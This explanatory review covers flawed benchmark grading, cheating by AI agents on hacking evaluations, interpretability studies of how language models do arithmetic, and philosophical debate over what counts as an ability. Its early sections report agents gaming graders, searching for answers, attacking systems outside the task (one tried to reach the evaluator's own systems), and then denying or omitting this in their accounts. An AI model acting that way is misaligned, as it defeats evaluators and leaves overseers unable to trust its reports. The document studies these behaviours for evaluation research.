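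CAISI responded by adding a rule that the agent must use the named flaw, and that taking the server down by generic means counts as a failure. It also relaxed an older rule that had treated looking up any additional information as cheating. Agents may now download a program's source code to study it, because human security researchers routinely do so.

*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by the benchmark's creators Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports another gap in the grading. In some tasks, the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The researchers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing one of the harder tasks of this type. The agent had been contacting the server itself, and the grader had checked only that the server was contacted. Once the server accepted traffic only from the web application, success rates on the three affected tasks fell by up to 10%.

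The second main fix had a larger effect. In nine tasks, agents had to attack a database, and the grader checked the database's records for a certain command. It gave credit even when the command was in a part of the query that the database never ran. Agents now have to extract a particular piece of data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Some of this drop may be because the new requirement is harder, since an agent could have carried out a real attack under the old rules without reaching the data. Neither fix deals with crashed servers, which CAISI handles through its new rule and transcript review.

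### AISI's study of five models

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers both successful and failed attempts to cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it fell outside the task's scope or broke its rules, and the agent took it to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A model reviewed the transcripts of AISI's hacking tests, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

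| Model | Test runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The order of neighbouring models in this table means little. With 475 runs, GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of each developer's training matter more.

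Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The most persistent attempt came on a task that AISI had misconfigured and that, like the tasks in ImpossibleBench, couldn't be solved honestly. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

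AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and as far as they know, they haven't missed a successful cheat. These rates therefore don't mean that AISI's published scores are too high by the same amount.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged an action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI accepts that some of these cases may have been real misunderstandings. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it followed the rules.

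The reasoning that models write while they work was also an unreliable record of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in question in 87% of cheating cases, because it controls how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Nearly all the cheating agents in Ozer and Nti's study had noted the conflict, but those tasks presented the agent with an explicit contradiction. In a hacking test, an agent can break the rules without anything drawing its attention to them.

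If an agent writes that an action would break the rules and then takes it, as some did, the reviewer has strong evidence. If the reasoning doesn't mention cheating, the reviewer learns little from it and has to study the actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening.

### Why estimates for Cybench differ

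Estimates of cheating on Cybench range from CAISI's 0.3% to 37.1%. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) reported the higher figure in *Every Model Cheats*, after running 22 models on the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty challenges. In their first condition, the agents had web search tools and no rule against looking up solutions, and 78 of their 210 passes involved cheating. In another condition, the prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The paper also cites an earlier audit in which Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful transcripts.

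Milner and her co-authors ran six models on Cybench and three other hacking benchmarks, and checked each transcript for an attack, or a valid chain of reasoning, that would have produced the flag. On Cybench, they found neither for 31.0% of the flags that agents recovered.

| Source | Rate | Share of | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, for CAISI | 0.3% | All transcripts | A person confirmed that a solution found online led to the pass |
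| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 3.4% | Successful transcripts | Searching for published solutions, or overwriting tests |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | 37.1% | Passes | Any sign of searching for the solution or probing for the flag |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strict warning | 5.9% | Passes | The same |
| Milner and colleagues | 31.0% | Recovered flags | No visible attack or valid derivation |

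The rates differ partly because their denominators differ. CAISI divided by all transcripts, including failures. Kouremetis and colleagues found 78 suspicious passes in 506 runs, so their rate calculated the same way would be 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

Internet access probably matters more. Kouremetis and his co-authors suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating, but this can't explain the gap with CAISI, whose prompt for Cybench also lacked a rule against looking up solutions. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through general programming tools, while the agents in the later study had search tools. An agent with a search tool and no rule against using it might reasonably take searching to be allowed, but that doesn't make a pass obtained by looking up the solution better evidence of hacking skill. The later study also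 used newer models.

The methods of detection also differ. CAISI required proof that the agent had found a solution and passed because of it. Kouremetis and colleagues marked any search that named the challenge or the competition, even if the agent found nothing useful and then solved the challenge honestly. Milner and colleagues included flags that agents came across. Across their four benchmarks, 151 of the unsupported flags were exposed in the test environment, while agents remembered or looked up 17. An exposed flag is often the designers' mistake, and removing it would fix the task.

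### Scoring a run that involved cheating

These percentages don't show how much cheating inflated the scores, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues propose counting only clean passes. In their first condition, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 challenges, but only 8 without any sign of cheating. It passed 20 when told to solve the challenges legitimately and 14 when given the strict warning, all of them clean. They estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance, which is too few to explain the jump from 8 to 20. Counting only clean passes in the first condition had apparently underestimated the model by more than half, and the raw score of 19 was closer to its best honest result.

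Other models show the pattern less strongly. Across all of them, the average share of challenges passed cleanly rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the milder instruction. Many of these agents could evidently follow the intended route when told to. The practical remedy is to close off the shortcut and rerun the test, because deleting suspicious passes from the old results marks agents as failing some challenges they could have passed by the intended route.

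How evaluators count cheating attempts can decide the result of an evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

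### What transcripts leave out

Transcript review can only detect what appears in the transcript. With the faulty database check in CVE-Bench, for example, the agent's commands would have looked like a normal attack followed by a success message. A reviewer would have had to know how the grader worked to see that the command never ran. Mohl and colleagues say this limitation makes their reviewers poorly suited to finding faults in the scoring code or the test environment.

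Reviewers may also share the designers' blind spots. CAISI's rubrics list known forms of cheating, and the "other" category helps only if a reviewing model can identify cheating that the rubrics don't describe. Giving reviewers the intended solution reduces false alarms, but it encourages them to treat the designers' method as the standard. They may then flag a sound attack that the designers didn't think of, or accept a weak task because the agent solved it in the expected way.

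In a study by Mohl and colleagues, reviewers noticed a flaw in CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research. The answers to some questions about a graph were written in the code that draws it, so an agent could answer without running the analysis. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported this before. But the same reviewers flagged nearly every CVE-Bench transcript as suspicious, because looking for hidden information is part of that task. They also treated missing software in CORE-Bench as a fault, although the designers had left it out on purpose.

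Using several reviewing models helps if they make different mistakes. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their first judge, although they were also testing it. They added a pattern search and human review to catch its errors. Milner and colleagues used judge models from two companies. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 transcripts without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that it lacked a demonstrated attack.

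Recalling an answer from memory is harder to detect than any of this, because it requires no action. In one run that Milner and colleagues describe, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it was supposed to analyse. It wrote that the challenge was well known and then gave the correct flag. Because the download had failed, the answer clearly hadn't come from the file. If the download had worked, the agent could have run a few ordinary commands before giving the same remembered flag, and the transcript might have looked like an honest solution. Some of the answers in the passes that Kouremetis and colleagues count as clean may also have been recalled, since the competitions behind their challenges took place between 2022 and 2024 and written solutions were available online.

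Even when a reviewer notices that a model relied on memory, it may be unclear whether that counts as a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 passed one CVE-Bench task with a secret key that appeared nowhere in the prompt or the tool output, and noted in a comment that the key was known. Two reviewing models and a human grader all marked this as only a possible flaw, because the key was public information about the software under attack, which an experienced human attacker might also have known.

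## Studies of the computation inside the model

A model that answers from memory may leave no sign of it in a transcript, but the recall still happens in its internal calculations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those calculations directly. They need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so outside researchers mostly work on freely downloadable models, while companies can also examine their own.

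A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, about 30 in most of the models described here. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and blocks of artificial neurons process the information at each token. A neuron produces a single number, and researchers say it fires when that number is large. After the last layer, the model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the highest-scoring one usually becomes its answer. A circuit is a set of heads, neurons or other components that together carry out a computation.

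### Finding information and then changing it

Researchers usually begin by locating the relevant information in the model. They run the model on many prompts, record its internal numbers, and train a simple program called a probe to read that information from them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 8B problems such as 226 − 68. Their probes could reliably read the correct answer only at the last token, and only from about halfway through the layers.

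A successful probe is correlational evidence. It shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For instance, a model might store the number of letters in "August", and a probe for word length would then succeed even if the model didn't use word length to work out a date. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that information a researcher can decode also affects the output.

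To get causal evidence, researchers change the information and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They may switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average, which they call ablation. Or they may run the model on two prompts and copy some internal numbers from one run into the other, which they call patching. Similarly, Pfungst moved his head on purpose and got Hans to tap whatever number he chose.

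*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes interventions like these on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. When the researchers suppressed components that seemed to represent Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, as expected if the answer depends on first identifying the state. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so a single answer can come from an intended and an unintended route at once.

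Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is necessary, by switching it off to see if the behaviour disappears, and whether it is sufficient, by disabling everything else to see if the behaviour survives. Circuits small enough to understand rarely pass both tests completely. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Backup routes and components that handle unusual cases may account for some of the rest.

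### Numbers as positions on circles

Addition is a good test case because researchers can write thousands of problems with known answers, and several very different methods would solve them. People learn at school to add one column at a time and carry, while many language models seem to represent numbers as points on circles and use those positions to add.

Imagine a clock face with *T* evenly spaced marks, so that counting up by *T* brings the hand back to where it started. *T* is the circle's period. A number *a* sits at an angle of 2π*a*/*T*, which gives it the coordinates

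cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

Only the remainder after dividing by *T* matters. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share a position, six tenths of the way round. To add *b*, one turns the hand by a further 2π*b*/*T*:

2π*a*/*T* + 2π*b*/*T* = 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*

Adding numbers therefore means adding angles. In the sum 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 has 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, or one full turn and 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. A model that stores coordinates could get the same result without ever calculating an angle, because the coordinates of a sum follow from those of its parts:

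cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The table shows the whole calculation on four circles.

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Total | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

The only number from 0 to 99 with all four of these positions is 95. The circle of period 100 would be enough on its own if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers there are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of period 2, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides, which rules out both mistakes. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that this is why the model has circles with shorter periods, but treats the question as open.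 The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, so a model that adds larger numbers also needs some record of their size.

### From small networks to language models

Researchers first worked out this method in tiny networks trained only to add. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied single-layer networks that had learned modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. They concluded that the networks were adding angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and found that some other small networks used a different one, which they called the Pizza. A Pizza network starts from the point midway between the two numbers' positions, which gives it half of the combined angle, and has to work out the full angle from that.

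Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three general-purpose language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77.2% and 98.0% right. A nine-term formula described much of how the models represented a number. One term stood for the number's size, and the other eight were its coordinates on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

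A good fit shows only a correlation, so Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted the formula's predictions into GPT-J. They gave the model one sum, replaced its representation of the first number with what the formula predicted for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the altered sum. The score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own internal values and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms. The formula had no useful effect when they fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order, so it does not work just because it has enough terms to fit anything.

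In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. They suspect that models use the trigonometric formulas above, but acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. The evidence for the Clock was weaker in Llama than in the other two models. On multiplication and whole-number division, the formula did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the internal numbers, so the models may also represent numbers in ways the circles miss.

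### A general method or a patchwork of rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They used patching to find the neurons that mattered most, about 200 per layer, and then checked which problems made each one fire. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fired on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raised the score of the right answer, 158, along with those of about 30 wrong ones. Other neurons followed different rules, such as firing when one of the two numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. Each rule is too weak to produce the answer alone, but many of them together raise the correct number's score.

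The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as rules of thumb like these. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a table of memorised sums. This matters when interpreting a test score because a general method should work on any numbers the model can represent, whereas a collection of rules may fail on some that the test doesn't include.

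*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Goodfire's post, provides evidence that both descriptions can fit the same neurons. The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that do much of the adding. Switching these off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

One of the 28 neurons helps with questions about the time of day. Part of it responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and another part when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron multiplies the two signals. It is one of several neurons that handle remainders after division by 5. On its own it looks like a rule of thumb, but the group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct position on the circle of period 5. Other groups do the same for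 other periods. Two neurons, for example, track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only those two, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer, as one would expect if the small circles help to separate close numbers.

The same neurons also handle months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. This surprised the researchers, because Llama's representations of the twelve months form a circle of their own, and moving round it would be an obvious way to find the answer. Feucht and colleagues confirmed the model's method by patching. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model usually answered February. When they inserted the result of the August question into an unrelated sum, it usually answered 14 and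 never a month. Sometimes it answered 114, which has the same position as 14 on all the circles they had found.

This method works on four kinds of question, so it isn't just a cue that happens to work on one test, though philosophers disagree about whether a sound method that few people would use counts as the real ability. The method can also be working when the model's final answer is wrong. Llama failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took its internal results from failed questions like this one and inserted them into ordinary sums. In 63% of cases, these results contained the correct sum, here 30. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June. Someone who judged its ability to add by its calendar answers would therefore underestimate it.

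The findings of these studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time, and a neuron that fires for certain remainders looks like a separate rule when examined alone. The studies still disagree about how well the neurons work together. On this point, the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B favours a general method, because the same neurons combine in the same way on different tasks. The method still has limits. When only the 28 neurons were active in layer 18, most of the new errors occurred when both numbers were large, and all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested also did worse with larger numbers.

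The result for Llama may not hold for other models. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and did not work out how the model turns the sum into a month. To change the answer by moving the sum's position on the circles, they had to make the signal about ten times as strong as normal. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that representations of numbers can look similar in different models but function in fundamentally different ways. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether circles appear depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If the model must produce a long answer as several tokens, it has to solve problems about remainders, and circles appear. If it produces the answer as one token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends partly on details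 of the training procedure.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and how it explains it

Lindsey and colleagues studied Haiku's arithmetic using circuit tracing. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model, described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. In this model, about 30 million units called features imitate Haiku's blocks of neurons. Features more often correspond to something a person can recognise. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph showing which features activated which others. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested it by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

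Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths. One path used approximate sizes, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used exact last digits, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough path needs to be accurate only to within about five. Haiku's second path tracks the last digit, as the circle of period 10 does.

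Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found a similar division of labour in an older model, according to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors. They reported in 2024 that GPT-2, after extra training on arithmetic, used long periods to estimate the size of a sum and short periods to work out its remainders.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation too and found the same features active, with no sign of carrying. Ordinary training does not require a model's explanation to match its calculation. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding formed separately, as training adjusted the weights to improve its answers.

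An expert grading Haiku's explanation would have found a correct answer and a valid method, but would have been wrong about how the model reached the answer. This is one example from one small model, which explained its answer only after giving it. When a model writes out a long calculation before answering, the later steps can depend on the earlier text, so the text may correspond more closely to what the model does.

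The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised list of sums would not explain why the model used the same component here. Like Llama's neurons for months, this suggests a reusable method, although the model still relies on a memorised table for single digits, as many people do.

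Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They estimate that even the successful cases, including Haiku's, captured only a small fraction of what was happening in the model.

### When more than one explanation fits

An explanation of a model can fit every example researchers have tried and still be wrong, much as a shortcut can work on every item in a test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that fires for these people might represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model may be choosing a person's grammatical gender from their profession, which would be a bias. To find out which it represents, researchers would have to test the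 neuron on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can be consistent with several algorithms, and one algorithm with several circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, add that interpretability research has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. They propose a way to check whether two models use the same method without specifying the method. They alter parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which produces many variants that should all share its method. If the two models use the same method, the internal representations of one model's variants should resemble the other model's about as closely as they resemble each other.

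To test this, Sun and Toneva wrote six methods for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two relied on counting. They built 100 networks for each method, and all 600 scored at least 96%. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the check could distinguish methods that the test scores could not. They also compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task about who receives an object in a sentence, where earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average agreement was high within each family (0.73 and 0.92) and low between them (0.13). These results are encouraging, but in both cases other evidence about the methods was already available, and the check is harder to judge without such evidence.

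A single model may also use different methods for different items on the same test. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that the usual way of finding circuits can hide this. They ran a standard circuit search on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The search returned one circuit that reproduced the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B well on both tasks, scoring 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model. But the circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search on the mixture had merged two mechanisms into one circuit, which could not be seen from that circuit's high scores.

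They then made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit from each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. Small changes to a task could greatly lower a circuit's score. In one model, a circuit found from questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Results for addition were more uniform. Both circuits worked on the other variant in three pairs and one did in the remaining two, but five pairs is a very small sample.

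A circuit averaged over all the items in a benchmark may therefore appear to explain a score that combines two routes, as a monkey's score did when the monkey matched some displays and remembered others. Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the items by which components matter for each one before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses, since items that use similar components could still involve different computations.

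Lee and colleagues assess four common families of methods against three scientific standards.

| Method | Can a test prove its claims wrong? | Can other studies reproduce them? | Do they predict new behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal numbers into features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which have to answer by way of concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
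| Attention maps, which show where a model's attention heads are looking | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method in the table meets all three standards. These verdicts are judgements, and the table omits patching, which produced much of the best evidence on addition. Lee and colleagues consider causal methods easier to prove wrong than descriptive ones, but they object that an intervention often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one prompt and fails on a similar one.

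Barez and colleagues add that researchers often report hand-picked examples and leave out failures, so readers can't tell how widely an explanation applies. They recommend repeating each analysis with different settings and reworded prompts, and comparing the effect of switching off a circuit with that of switching off an equally large random set of components. Most of the explanations that have passed any of these checks concern small tasks with one-word answers. A model that writes several pages of reasoning to answer a benchmark question produces thousands of words, and nobody has traced a computation of that length in comparable detail.

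### Disabling abilities to check a benchmark

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out what whole benchmarks measure without tracing any circuit in full. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts. For each ability, they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and used these to estimate which weights in a model mattered most for answering them. They then set the top 1.024% of the weights in its blocks of neurons to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. If a benchmark depends on an ability, its score should fall when that ability's weights are gone. They measure this with an Ability Impact Score:

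impact = (ordinary score − score after the damage) / (ordinary score − score from guessing)

An impact of 1 means that without the weights the model does no better than guessing, and an impact of 0 means that losing them makes no difference.

Several benchmarks did not depend most on the abilities their names suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, depended most on recalling facts and understanding relationships within a passage, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. The model scored one or two percentage points higher on LogiQA without its weights for recalling facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the model towards plausible wrong answers on this test, where the passage contains everything it needs.

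These conclusions depend on the weights being specific to the ability, and some of the published scores cast doubt on that. The table compares the model's scores on GSM8K and NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions. Before the damage, they were 77.3% and 17.9%, respectively.

| Disabled ability | GSM8K score | Impact | NQ-Open score | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 0.04 | 13.6% | 0.24 |
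| Recall of details from a passage | 73.5% | 0.05 | 12.0% | 0.33 |

Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered scores more on factual questions than on math problems. Trivia is unlikely to require more quantitative reasoning than arithmetic, so the weights probably serve many purposes. The model's few correct answers on NQ-Open may also be easy to disrupt with any kind of damage. The loss of only three points on GSM8K could mean that the benchmark requires little quantitative reasoning, or that most of the ability survived. The circuits for addition suggest that it could survive, since models often have several components that contribute to the same answer. Removing more weights would not necessarily settle the question. When the researchers zeroed weights in the attention heads as well, GSM8K scores fell to about 10%, but the model also started to produce repetitive, incoherent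 text.

Kim and colleagues asked ten experts to check a sample of the questions they had used to locate the abilities. The experts identified the intended ability 92.2% of the time, which shows that the questions look as if they require it, but a model may still answer them in another way. A language model wrote the questions, which have four options each, and Chandak and colleagues suspected that machine-written options make the right answer easier to pick out. If Llama used such cues on the questions about deduction, Kim and colleagues would have located the weights for spotting those cues and labelled them deductive reasoning. They used these ten new tests to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended, and the tests themselves need the same check.

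## Arguments over whether an unfamiliar method counts as the ability

Even if researchers could trace everything a model does to answer a question, they would still have to decide whether its method counts as the ability they wanted to measure. Philosophers were arguing about this decades before language models existed.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Some people took the test to suggest a definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block tried to refute that definition with an imaginary machine.

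Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep that party's replies consistent, they write what his Aunt Bertha might say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

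Block concludes that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent, even counting everything it would have said in answer to other questions, because how the system produces the behaviour also matters. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences of 20 words each. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of that length, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because his opponents were offering a definition, which one conceivable counterexample can refute. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as storing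 a single reply to each thing the judge might say. But if the judge types half of the sentences, the table would still need to cover 10⁷⁵⁰ possible sequences of remarks.

Block's reply defeats the definition, but behaviour can still be good evidence. No real machine could hold his table, so a machine that talks sensibly for an hour with a judge who can ask anything must be using a method that needs less storage. A fixed test provides much less evidence of this kind. A table for a benchmark of 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 entries, and a model trained on leaked answers may contain something close to such a table. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, but a table for 20-digit numbers would need nearly 10⁴⁰. The number of questions a tester could have asked therefore matters more for ruling out memorisation than the number the model got right.

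The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested fixing the definition by requiring a system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that accepting this requirement means conceding his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that some human thinking may also rely on searches that grow exponentially, and may succeed only because everyday problems are short.

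### Generality instead of resemblance

Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working the way people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out one kind of process without requiring any other. The lookup machine lacks a certain richness of processing, he says, though he admits he can't say much about what that richness is.

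Millière and Rathkopf offer a more definite standard by asking how general and flexible the method is. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that when a model matches people by a different strategy, the difference itself shows that the strategy isn't general. Evidence that a method is unusual doesn't settle whether it is general. Llama's way of adding, which uses positions on circles, is certainly unusual, but only tests on more numbers and more kinds of problem can show how far it works.

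They consider the objection that human thinking should be the standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text people wrote. They agree that researchers have to start by looking for abilities like ours, but don't think every feature of the human version should be a requirement. If the definition of an ability included how brains physically carry it out, no computer could have the ability, and no experiment on computers could show otherwise.

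Their standard excludes a table of memorised sums, but Block's machine is harder to exclude. It has a reply for everything a judge could type in an hour, so it never faces a new case. A critic of the machine could say that it would fail in the second hour, but then the verdict depends on how long a conversation has to be. Otherwise the critic has to object to the process itself, as Block does.

### When a model fails for an unrelated reason

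Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model can fail a task because of side demands that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. Testers may overlook these demands because people meet them without effort. Their main example comes from Hu and Frank, who in 2024 tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was the better sentence. The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Models often did better on the second method. Some of them could evidently track grammar but were bad at answering questions about it.

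According to Millière and Rathkopf, a side demand must lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability. Answering questions about grammar meets both conditions, since young children speak grammatically long before they can discuss grammar.

Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In one comparison, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

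Some failures come from a lack of computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The same model, given the same question, preferred "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks" after more.

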